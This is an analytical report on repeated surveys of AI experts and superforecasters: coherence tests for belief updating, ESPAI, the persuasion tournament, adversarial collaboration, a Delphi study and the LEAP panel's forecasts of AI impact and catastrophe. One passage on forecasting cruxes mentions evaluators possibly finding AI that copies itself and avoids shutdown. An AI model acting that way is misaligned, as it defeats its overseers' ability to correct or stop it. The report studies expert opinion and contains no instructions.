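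A coherent person can give at most a 1 in x chance to their estimate rising x-fold, so someone at 1% should be at least 90% sure of never reaching 10%. Carlsmith noticed a related mistake in his own estimates. He had published a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI systems would exist by then, which together implied a risk of less than 8% if the systems arrived. He realised that he expected to be far more frightened than that when they did.

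Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the principle into a test that needs no opinion about what the right probability is. Write π for a person's probability. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in π, and uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent person, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. The proof takes two lines. If π changes to π′, movement minus uncertainty reduction is

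(π′ − π)² − [π(1 − π) − π′(1 − π′)] = (2π − 1)(π − π′)

The expected value of π′ is π, so the right-hand side is zero on average. People can change their minds a lot, but on average they should become more certain as they do.

Suppose someone's estimate goes from 10% to 25% and back to 10%. Each step is 0.15, so the movement is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045. Uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.1875 and returns to 0.09, for a net reduction of zero. Because the person ends up no more certain than before, all 0.045 of the movement is excess.

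A single path like this doesn't prove that someone is incoherent, because a coherent person might well follow it. Suppose the first piece of evidence has a 40% chance of moving them from 10% to 25% and a 60% chance of moving them to zero, which averages 10%, as it should. From 25%, the next piece of evidence might have a five in six chance of moving them back to 10% and a one in six chance of moving them to 100%, which averages 25%. The path from 10% to 25% and back then has a probability of one in three. The people who went straight to zero balance it out, since they lost a lot of uncertainty with little movement.

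Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much one person's beliefs must move to reject coherence at the usual 5% level. For someone who starts at 10%, their bound is 1.64. Reaching it would take 37 round trips between 10% and 25%, or about six years in a monthly survey. The bound is conservative, but even a much tighter one would seldom reject coherence for any individual.

### Testing a whole panel

Averaging over many paths makes the test far more powerful, and Augenblick and Rabin suggest using it once total movement reaches about 3. They applied it to 3,408 people who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Movement was 20% greater than the reduction in uncertainty. The excess was partly a stable trait. Among the more active forecasters, excess movement in the first and second halves of a year had a correlation of 0.71.

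Estimates of AI catastrophe are harder to test, partly because they are so small. A change from 5% to 7% adds only 0.0004 to total movement, so a panel would need 7,500 changes of that size to reach a total of 3. Reporting noise adds twice its variance to the excess at every step. If the noise has a standard deviation of three percentage points, it adds 0.0018 each time, over four times the movement from the real change. Augenblick and Rabin argue that noise cannot explain their own result, since it would need a standard deviation of about 13 points for beliefs near 50%. But for a person whose true estimate is 5%, ordinary rounding could add more movement than real changes in belief do.

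Shared news is a worse problem. Suppose one alarming discovery raises the estimates of all 339 panel members from 10% to 25%. Total movement is 7.6, well above the suggested minimum, and each person's uncertainty has risen. A naive calculation would overwhelmingly reject coherence, but the panel has seen only one event, which might have had a 40% chance of happening. Augenblick and Rabin allow for forecasters reacting to common information, but they have 291 events to average over, while a panel that repeats one question about extinction has only one. For low probabilities, the test also comes close to measuring whether estimates rise on average (at 10%, excess movement is 0.8 times the average rise), and a single run of bad news can cause such a rise even among sensible people.

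The test applies to individuals, and a group median can fail it even when every member passes. Suppose a hundred people all start at 10% and each then examines a different piece of evidence, which always looks worrying if the danger is real and looks worrying one time in three if it is not. By the rules of probability, people who see worrying evidence should move to 25% and the rest to zero. There is a 90% chance that the danger is not real, in which case about two-thirds of the group drop to zero and the median almost certainly does too. In the other 10% of cases, everyone moves to 25%. The median's expected value is therefore about 2.5%, down from 10%, although nobody expected their own estimate to fall on average.

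The mean does better here, as its expected value stays at 10%, but it moves too little. When there is no danger, it falls only to about 8%, even though a group that pooled its evidence would know the answer was zero. Bordalo and colleagues found something similar among their economic forecasters by checking whether revisions predicted later errors. The average forecast tended to move too little in 17 of the 22 series, while individual forecasters tended to move too far in 14 of them. A plausible explanation is that people overreact to what they have seen themselves and ignore what the others have seen. Analysts therefore need the individual answers to tell whether the members of a group update too little, even when the group figure does.

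### When no change is a change

Forecasts with a fixed end date should drift even if there is no news. Suppose someone gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe within 24 years and thinks the risk is the same in every year, which statisticians call a constant hazard. After a fifth of the time has passed without a catastrophe, the chance for the remaining 19.2 years is

1 − 0.98^0.8 ≈ 1.6%

This fall is almost entirely predictable, but it does not break the rule about expected changes, because the 99.6% chance of a 0.4-point fall was offset by a 0.4% chance of a catastrophe, which would have raised the probability to 100%. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe. His victory becomes slightly more likely each day that he avoids one.

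A panel member who still says 2% after those five years has therefore become more worried, since the implied risk per year has risen by a quarter. The drift is too small to notice from month to month, and rounding would hide it for longer. It also depends on when people expect the danger. Someone who expects all of the risk to fall in the last ten years, when AI systems will be more capable, learns nothing from five quiet years and should still say 2%. To interpret an unchanged answer to a question with a fixed end date, the organisers need to ask when people expect the risk as well as how large they think it is.

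## What happened when AI forecasters were first asked twice?

Before LEAP first repeated a question in the spring of 2026, a few research teams had asked the same people more than once about the future of AI. In one study, the two surveys were three years apart, with no intervention in between. In three others, the organisers did something in between that could change people's answers, such as having them argue with each other or showing them what everyone else had said.

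When someone changes their answer after three ordinary years, the change reflects whatever they have seen and read in the meantime, plus noise. A change after a few weeks of organised debate is also partly noise, but it mostly reflects the debate and, to a lesser extent, any news from those weeks. People who aren't persuaded by argument may still revise a forecast when a surprising AI system comes out, so a group whose forecasts don't change during two months of debate could change them a lot over two years.

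### The same researchers three years later

In late 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 352 people who had answered ESPAI in 2016 for a new survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Eighty-four replied, and 49 gave forecasts of high-level machine intelligence that the team could match with their earlier ones.

In 2016, the combined forecast of these 49 people gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2062. By 2019, that date had moved to 2076. A new sample of conference authors gave 2060, close to the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for everyone who answered in 2016. ESPAI's own figure for 2016 was 2061 because its organisers combined the individual forecasts differently. Taken at face value, the original respondents had come to expect high-level machine intelligence later, but the new respondents kept the overall date steady, so repeated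 surveys of new samples would hide the change.

That reading has two problems. The team kept the 2016 definition for returning respondents but gave the new sample one that was easier to meet, in which machines had to outperform the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The different wording may therefore explain some of the 16-year gap between the two groups in 2019. Also, the 14-year shift among the matched respondents was not statistically significant.

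With only 49 people, it would have been hard for any plausible shift to reach significance. Zhang and colleagues' main tests gave p-values of about 0.1, meaning that a difference this large would turn up roughly one time in ten if nothing had changed. If the estimate is roughly normally distributed, the shift was 1.64 standard errors, which makes the standard error about 8.5 years (14/1.64). It follows that

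smallest shift that would have been significant: 1.96 × 8.5 ≈ 17 years

true shift needed for an 80% chance of a significant result: 2.8 × 8.5 ≈ 24 years

These figures are rough, because the tests compared whole probability curves and not only their midpoints. They suggest that the data are consistent with a shift of anywhere from three years earlier to 31 years later. A panel like this would have had only about a one in three chance of finding a statistically significant result for the 13-year shift that ESPAI recorded between 2022 and 2023. The team would have needed about 143 matched people, or two in five of the original respondents, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 14-year shift.

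The result also depended on which of ESPAI's two question formats people received, fixed years or fixed probabilities. Each matched person received the same format both times.

| Format | Matched people | Estimate | Median in 2016 | Median in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed years | 22 | Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Fixed years | 22 | Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Fixed years | 22 | Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |
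| Fixed probabilities | 27 | Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
| Fixed probabilities | 27 | Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Fixed probabilities | 27 | Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |

The 22 people who gave probabilities became much more doubtful. Their median probability for the next 40 years more than halved, even though the later end date, 2059 instead of 2056, should have raised it slightly. The 27 people who gave years hardly changed their forecasts, and their median date for an even chance moved from about 2063 to 2059. The p-values were 0.026 for the first group and 0.86 for the second. With two tests, at least one p-value would be as low as 0.026 about 5% of the time even if nobody had changed their mind. The increased doubt among these 22 people is therefore only a hint, and it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence that AI researchers in general became more sceptical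 between 2016 and 2019.

Zhang and colleagues compared answers from the same 68 people in both surveys on whether advanced AI would be good or bad for humanity. Each person divided 100% among ESPAI's five long-run outcomes, which the team scored from 2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad". The average score barely changed between the surveys, falling by 0.006 with a standard error of 0.092.

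That standard error also shows that individual scores changed a good deal. Multiplying it by √68 gives a standard deviation of about 0.76 for the change in one person's score. If the changes were roughly normally distributed, the average person's score moved by about 0.6 in one direction or the other, equivalent to shifting 15 percentage points between "extremely good" and "extremely bad". Some of this movement must be noise, and two surveys aren't enough to estimate how much. But it is direct evidence that the average among AI researchers can stay the same while individual answers change a lot.

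A moderate rise in worry could also have gone undetected. The mean probability that ESPAI respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome rose by five percentage points between 2016 and 2022. If every matched respondent had moved five points from the best outcome to the worst, the average score would have fallen by 0.2, and a panel this size would have had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting that drop.

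The matched forecasts of specific milestones are harder to use, because they came from only 41 people and each milestone had fewer than ten matched pairs. The question also changed. In 2016 the survey asked when each milestone would be feasible, and in 2019 it asked when someone would have achieved it and made it public, which can only happen later. Even so, the new sample gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 milestones, and its date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller was about 25 years earlier. The matched respondents showed no clear change overall, and where their dates did get later, the new wording could be the reason. Some respondents were asked about fixed numbers of years ahead, and the organisers changed these from 10, 20 and 50 to 1, 5 and 10, so they couldn't directly compare those answers.

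For its own matched comparison in 2022, AI Impacts recontacted people from both the 2016 and 2019 surveys. ESPAI gives each respondent a random selection of its questions, so the organisers made sure these people got the questions they had answered before. They also added some questions from the 2019 survey. Some respondents could therefore have given answers on three dates, which would have helped to separate noise from lasting changes in their views. But AI Impacts' account of the 2022 results includes no results from this matched group, and the 2019 comparison still seems to be the only one published from the ESPAI series.

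### Four months of paid persuasion

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether experts and skilled forecasters could change each other's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Thirty-two of the experts specialised in AI, and the rest in other threats, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, or in long-run risks generally.

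*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that participants worked through four stages and could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They discussed the questions within their own teams before experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments.

The final median forecasts for extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts, the figures that Grace and colleagues cite. In *Forecasting existential risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and his co-authors reported "minimal convergence of beliefs" during the tournament. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues also concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's beliefs.

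This is puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence impartially, because each side had learned that a large group of capable people disagreed with it. Karger and colleagues suggest that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where they would never face the embarrassment of being proved wrong. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

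The first of those findings also has an innocent explanation, because someone who expects the danger to come from systems that don't exist yet should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for the century. The second finding is harder to excuse, because misjudging other people's forecasts is a mistake whatever AI turns out to do.

Some participants later gave more mundane reasons. One said the two groups began talking only after months of work, when effort was flagging and posting in the discussions was optional. Another doubted that comment threads were adequate and had wanted to go through people's assumptions on calls. If they are right, the tournament shows more about how hard it is to run a long argument online than about how stubborn the participants were.

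The participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organisers had detailed forecasts and written reasons from 169 people. Asking them for the same forecasts six months later would have shown whether events could change minds that arguments had not, but the tournament was not set up to do that.

### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive version in April and May 2023, an adversarial collaboration in which people with opposing views worked together to find out why they disagreed. The organisers recruited 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned experts.

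Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and in video calls. The Forecasting Research Institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

| Group | People | Median hours spent | Median at the start | Median at the end |
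|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 11 | 80 | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 11 | 31 | 25% | 20% |

The gap between the medians narrowed by a fifth, from 24.9 points to 19.9, but there are good reasons to doubt that the debate caused this. In a group of 11, the median is one person's answer, so one member moving from 25% to 20% could have produced the whole change. Many participants said their updates had nothing to do with arguments made during the project. The project also began only weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, and no comparison group made the same forecasts without the debate. The organisers concluded that neither group had moved substantially towards the other.

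Entrenched views are common in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports whether researchers thought a collaboration had changed their own or their opponent's beliefs. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. These are recollections, which are weaker evidence than forecasts recorded before and after a collaboration.

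The organisers considered four explanations for the gap. The first was that participants hadn't tried hard enough or hadn't understood each other. The organisers found moderate evidence against this, because participants had spent dozens of hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well.

The second was that the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. To test it, participants looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by about 2030 and would most change their estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations more than theory, and its absence would reassure the concerned group. But for a typical pair of opponents,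 one of the top cruxes was expected to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap. By the participants' own estimates, even a decisive answer would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place, so a panel that found the two groups still far apart in 2030 would roughly match what both had predicted.

The evidence was stronger for the third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the long run. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance at more than 95% of economically relevant tasks by 2100. They were also fairly close on the chance that AI would have severe effects within 1,000 years, such as extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics put it at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping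 the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

So a large part of the disagreement was about when things would go wrong. On a question that ends in 2100, this appears as a gap between 0.12% and 20%, and the answers to that question alone don't show whether a sceptic thinks AI is safe or expects the danger in later centuries. If a sceptic who expects later danger came to expect the same events sooner, their answer could rise many times over even if their view of the eventual danger stayed the same.

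The organisers' last explanation was that the two groups had different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Such disagreements predated the project's discussions of AI, and eight weeks was a short time to resolve them.

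One highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk over time. The people whose beliefs a panel tracks can therefore treat its results as evidence about AI risk, but reports of shifting opinion could also cause further shifts.

### Three rounds in three months

A Delphi study collects judgements from a group of experts, shows them the anonymous results and asks them again, usually more than once. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 272 experts in a project led by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland.

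In the first round, in September 2025, experts rated whichever of 24 AI risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Experts could also explain their reasoning in writing.

In October the organisers sent everyone histograms of the group's ratings, the written comments without names, and summaries of those comments. In one AI-written summary, on the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, some experts doubted that current safeguards would be enough and others denied that AI had goals of its own. The experts could then revise their ratings. The organisers repeated this in November using the October results, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds.

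At the end of the process, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm within five years was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming existing practices continued. The highest was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues don't report how far answers moved between rounds, so we can't tell from their paper whether the feedback changed anyone's mind.

This affects what the study's "consensus" means. On questions such as who is most responsible for a risk, Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median on a five-point scale. The experts may have converged on those answers after seeing the histograms, or they may have agreed from the start. The team considered criteria based on how stable the answers were between rounds, which would have helped distinguish these cases, but judged them harder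 for readers to interpret. The team's data are public, so other researchers may be able to calculate how much the answers changed.

Even then, the figures would be hard to compare with those from an ordinary panel. Seeing a histogram may draw people towards the middle of the group, but the survey also filled in each person's previous answers to save time, which makes it easy to leave them unchanged. Saeri and colleagues also list clearing up misunderstood definitions as a benefit of a Delphi. An expert who misread "catastrophic" in September could correct the rating in October without changing any belief about AI.

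A study could isolate the effect of the feedback by re-asking all the experts but showing the group's results to only a random half. Any difference between the halves would be due to the feedback, because news and noise would affect both equally. The half without feedback would be a small ordinary panel, although two months is a short time to observe real revisions. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the questions over a longer period to follow how expert judgement changes as AI systems become more capable.

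## What has the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel found on asking the same people again?

The Forecasting Research Institute designed LEAP to follow the same people for at least three years, with no organised debates in between. So far the institute has published one comparison of members' answers at two dates. Experts and superforecasters expected AI to change society more than they had nine months earlier, but the question did not cover whether the change would be dangerous.

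### Who is on the panel

Murphy and colleagues wanted LEAP to include the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult about AI. Unlike ESPAI, LEAP covers four fields, with a separate list of names for each.

| Field | Main sources of names | People on the list | Took part from the list | Experts in the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | Highly cited authors, authors of top-rated conference papers | 719 | 61 (8%) | 76 |
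| Economics | Highly cited authors, a standing panel of US economists, people attending conferences on AI | 773 | 66 (9%) | 68 |
| Industry | Contributors to leading AI models, staff of well-funded AI companies | 1,640 | 57 (3%) | 76 |
| Policy | Research staff at institutions prominent in AI policy | 881 | 96 (11%) | 119 |
| **Total** | | **4,013** | **280 (7%)** | **339** |

The last column counts people by their current job, so a computer scientist who has moved to an AI company appears under industry. The panel is larger than the 280 people in the previous column, presumably because some members were recruited in other ways. The institute invited everyone on *TIME* magazine's 2023 and 2024 lists of the most influential people in AI, 12 of whom took part, and let experts recommend colleagues, which led to 172 more invitations.

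About half of the computer scientists and four-fifths of the economists are professors. Twenty of the 76 industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. LEAP's 7% participation rate is lower than ESPAI's 15% in 2023, but LEAP asks for far more of people's time.

Superforecasters were much easier to recruit, and 60 of the 67 the institute invited joined. The public group has about 1,400 members, mostly people who had worked hard on the institute's earlier studies. The organisers then looked for more Republicans over 50 and more people whose education had ended with high school, because few from either group had responded. They also weight the experts' and the public's answers to match the populations that each group is supposed to represent.

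Each survey has five or six questions. In some, respondents estimate the probability of an event. In others, they estimate a quantity, such as the share of working hours in which people will use AI, usually by giving the values it has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Members also explain their forecasts in writing, and they wrote 1.7 million words in the first three waves. Because the panel asks the same people again, an analyst can compare a member's explanations from before and after a changed forecast to see whether the member cites new evidence or gives the same reasons for a different number.

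Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, superforecasters earn $1,000, and members of the public get $8 a survey. If everyone answered every month, this would cost about $870,000 a year before any prizes, nearly nine times what AI Impacts paid ESPAI's respondents in 2023. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to help set up the expert panel, less than two years of full payments would cost.

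The prizes reward well-argued explanations and accurate forecasts. The institute scores accuracy with proper scoring rules, formulas under which people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. This gives members a reason to think carefully about questions that will have an answer soon. They have much less reason to do so for a forecast about 2040, and a prize for predicting a global catastrophe would motivate hardly anyone.

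### A percentage that was not a probability

In one of the first questions, members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and gave the probability that the world would most closely resemble each. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Murphy and colleagues reported in a November 2025 paper that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

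The survey had asked what percentage of LEAP's members would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the state of AI, not how likely each scenario was. The two can be very different. For example, someone who is sure that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not give her a 55% chance of winning.

Suppose a panel member thinks the rapid scenario has a probability q of coming true. If it does, she expects a share a of the panel to choose "rapid", and if it does not, she expects a share b to choose it anyway. The average share she should expect is

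qa + (1 − q)b

This is also her best answer under the question's scoring rule, which penalises squared error. An answer of 23% could come from someone who gives the scenario a 21% chance and trusts her colleagues to recognise it (a = 90%, b = 5%), or equally from someone who gives it a 5% chance but thinks a fifth of the panel will choose "rapid" whatever happens (a = 85%, b = 20%).

Two readers pointed out the mistake on an online forum that month, and the institute corrected the paper, which now reports that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP's members to choose the rapid scenario. The institute still defended the question, arguing that people may well dispute in 2030 which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Its critics replied that the point of asking experts is to learn what they think will happen. They also doubted that people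 working through several pages of scenarios had noticed they were being asked to predict the panel's vote, and a superforecaster on the panel admitted that he had misread the question.

The critics are right that no correction to the paper can recover the missing probabilities, because some members probably answered the question as written and others the simpler one they thought they saw. But the mistake does less to weaken the paper's broader finding that most experts expect slower progress than the heads of AI companies do. A member who read the question correctly and answered 23% could think rapid progress more likely than not only if they also expected fewer than half of the panel to recognise it when it came.

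The problem could be worse for a trend. If the average answer rose from 23% to 30% in a later wave, members might think rapid progress more likely, or they might only be more confident that their colleagues would notice it. They might also have read about the dispute and understood the question properly for the first time. Asking for a plain probability would solve this from then on, but the new answers couldn't be compared with those from 2025. Keeping the old wording would preserve the series but leave it unclear what the answers measure.

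The institute could give each wording to a random half of the experts and use the gap between the halves' average answers to link the old series to a new one. With 170 people in each half and a standard deviation of 20 points, that gap would have a standard error of about 2.2 points (20 × √(2/170)), so the link would be accurate only to within about four points either way. The test would also measure only the current gap. If members now read the question more carefully because of the dispute, the gap in 2025 was different and can no longer be measured.

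A question can have this problem even when its wording is clear. LEAP gives members background figures, and for the question about working hours it used an early draft of a paper that put the share of hours worked with AI assistance at 2%. A later draft implied about 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030. Anyone who reached that forecast by multiplying the 2% figure by nine would have said about 37% if shown the later figure. If the institute repeats the question with the better figure, some of the change in the answers may come from the correction.

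In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in a form that clearly calls for a probability. Members gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, meaning roughly an AI system that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The institute reports a median of 80% among experts, who put the most likely timing around 2050. The answer still depends on who belongs to the panel by then and how they vote.

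### The first repeated question

Murphy and colleagues had planned to start repeating questions in the panel's second year. The first repeat came slightly early, in Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question, first asked in Wave 1 in the summer of 2025, was how much AI will have changed human society by 2040.

The answers use the Technological Richter Scale, which Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at Level 7, a "technology of the decade", electricity is at Level 8, the technology of a century, and agriculture is at Level 9, the technology of a millennium. The rise of humans is at Level 10. Each member divides 100% probability among the levels, and that person's expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities. The table shows the average expected level among people who answered both times.

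| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

An expert's answer would rise by 0.20 if they moved 20 percentage points of probability up one level, for example from "like credit cards" to "like electricity". Nine months is a short time for the average expert to shift that much, especially since the nearer deadline should on its own have lowered the answers slightly.

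Of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% (about 195 people) finished within one level of where they had started, 15% (about 40) rose by more than a level and 11% (about 29) fell by more than a level. So while the published averages were rising, nearly 30 members gave answers suggesting they had become much less impressed by AI's prospects, a change those averages alone would not have revealed.

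Some of the 74% may have changed their opinions, because a band of one level either way is wide. Someone who moves from 7.5 to 8.4 stays inside it despite moving more than four times as far as the average expert.

The share of matched experts who thought Level 8 was the most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose Level 7 in 2025 (38%) and Level 8 in 2026 (43%).

These shifts look larger than the change in the averages because a small change in a person's answers can change their favourite level. Someone with 34% on Level 7 and 33% on Level 8 would switch by moving one point from the first to the second. The totals don't show how many experts switched or where Level 8's new supporters came from. At least 15% of experts must have switched, but the figure would be 91% if everyone who chose Level 8 in 2025 had abandoned it and others had taken their place. Most of the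 new supporters probably came up from lower levels, since the average rose, but some may have come down from Level 9 or 10. A table of how many experts moved between each pair of levels would answer both questions.

### How far did experts move towards the top of the scale?

The results for everyone who answered, including people who took part only once, suggest that experts moved mostly towards Level 8, although the institute described the change as a move towards higher levels such as Level 9. The average expert gave a 63% chance that AI would reach at least Level 8 in the 2025 survey and 70% in the 2026 survey. The chance of reaching Level 9 or above rose less, from 32% to 35%. The 2026 figure was made up of 24% for Level 9 and 11% for Level 10.

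An expected level equals the sum of the probabilities of reaching at least Level 1, at least Level 2 and so on up to Level 10, so these figures can be compared with the rise of 0.20. The three-point rise for Level 9 and above contributes only 0.03, and the seven-point rise for Level 8 and above contributes 0.07. Unless the chance of Level 10 rose a lot, most of the remaining 0.10 must have come from lower levels. The comparison is approximate, since the 0.20 comes from matched experts and the other figures from everyone. It suggests that many experts have stopped thinking AI might turn out to be a fairly ordinary technology, and that rather fewer have come to believe it will rival agriculture.

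The rise from 32% to 35% is small enough that a change in membership could explain it, and the institute has not published a figure for Level 9 and above based only on people who answered both times. The rise in the expected level was measured among those people, so a change in membership can't explain it.

### Could the rise be chance?

The institute's summary gives the averages without standard errors, but its count of large changes allows a rough estimate. If individual changes follow a normal distribution, and 15% of them are above +1 and 11% below −1, their standard deviation is

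2 ÷ (1.04 + 1.23) ≈ 0.88 levels

where 1.04 and 1.23 are the numbers of standard deviations that cut off the top 15% and the bottom 11%. The panel had 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 or so of the 264 matched people were experts. That gives

experts: 0.88/√204 ≈ 0.06

superforecasters: 0.88/√60 ≈ 0.11

Both rises are more than three times their standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation for either. The normal curve used to estimate those errors implies an average rise of only 0.08, which is less than either group reported, so the real distribution must have a different shape. Weighting the answers would also make the errors larger. But the errors would have to be more than one and a half times as large before either result stopped being statistically significant.

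Superforecasters appear to have moved about twice as far as experts, but this is much less certain. The two rises differ by 0.19, with a standard error of about 0.13, so a gap of that size could easily arise by chance. The large changes are inconclusive too. If big rises and big falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 29 would occur more than one time in five. The evidence that opinion rose comes from the averages, which also include the many smaller changes.

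On the same assumptions, the typical member's answer moved up or down by about 0.7 of a level, roughly three times the 0.24-level rise in the average for the whole matched group. Some of this movement is surely noise, because dividing 100% among ten levels is awkward and few people would do it identically twice in a week. If noise in each answer had a standard deviation of 0.62 levels, it would account for the entire spread of individual changes (0.62 × √2 ≈ 0.88), leaving only a modest rise that everyone shared. The institute has not reported asking anyone the question again after a few days, so this possibility cannot be ruled out. Describing the 29 people whose answers fell sharply as converts to scepticism would be a mistake until a third answer shows whether they stayed there.

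The institute cannot tell from these numbers what caused the shared rise. AI systems improved over those nine months, but members had also spent the time answering LEAP surveys and could have read the published results of the first survey. On 8 May, three days before Wave 8 closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours. When the wave opened, the best result had been an hour and a half. Members who answered after METR's report might have been reacting to news that earlier respondents had not seen.

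### More impact, but not necessarily more danger

The Technological Richter Scale measures how much a technology changes society, for better or worse. A member who expects AI to cure most diseases and a member who expects it to kill a billion people could both put it at Level 10. A rise in the panel's ratings could therefore reflect growing hope, growing fear or both.

Other answers from Wave 8 give a reason not to assume that the rise in expected impact reflects fear. Asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, 69.8% of superforecasters and 57.5% of experts expected it to be positive, compared with 42% of the public. Superforecasters also had the largest rise in expected impact, and the public expected the least change. The institute asked this question only once, so superforecasters may have been even more optimistic in 2025 and may since have come to see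 AI as both more important and more dangerous.

### The first figures on catastrophe

LEAP first asked its members systematically about disaster in Wave 9, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period by the end of that period. Members estimated the chance that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe overall, if progress up to 2030 is slow, and if it is rapid. The overall figures for AI appear in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). All figures in the table are expert medians.

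| AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For a catastrophe from any cause, the overall medians were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

LEAP's figure of 5% by 2100 is not directly comparable with ESPAI's median for extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years, although the two numbers match. Unlike ESPAI's question, LEAP's includes disasters that most of humanity survives and excludes a loss of human control in which few people die. The period it covers also ends about 25 years sooner.

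The institute summarises the effect of rapid progress as a fivefold increase in risk. That fits the medians for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve to one. Neither ratio isolates the effect of faster progress, because someone imagining rapid progress may also imagine weaker regulation or a more intense race between countries, and their forecast will include the danger from those.

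Asking about each scenario separately will be most useful when the institute repeats the questions. For any one person, the overall risk should equal

P(slow) × risk if slow + P(moderate) × risk if moderate + P(rapid) × risk if rapid

Suppose an expert gives the three scenarios probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 under each at 2%, 4% and 10%. Her overall estimate is 4.6%. A year later, AI has advanced faster than she expected, and she changes the probabilities to 20%, 40% and 40%. Her overall estimate rises to 6%, although she thinks each scenario is as dangerous as before. She would also have reached 6% if she had kept the original probabilities and raised the risk under rapid progress from 10% to 17%.

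Those two changes of mind have very different implications for policy, because the first expert has learned something about the speed of AI progress and the second about its safety. Wave 8 suggests that LEAP's experts, like the first expert, have come to expect more from AI, and this alone should raise their estimates of catastrophe a little. To separate the two kinds of change, the institute would need to repeat the risk questions for each scenario and also ask how likely the scenarios are. The flaw in the 2025 question matters most here, because the answers on likelihood need to be real probabilities.

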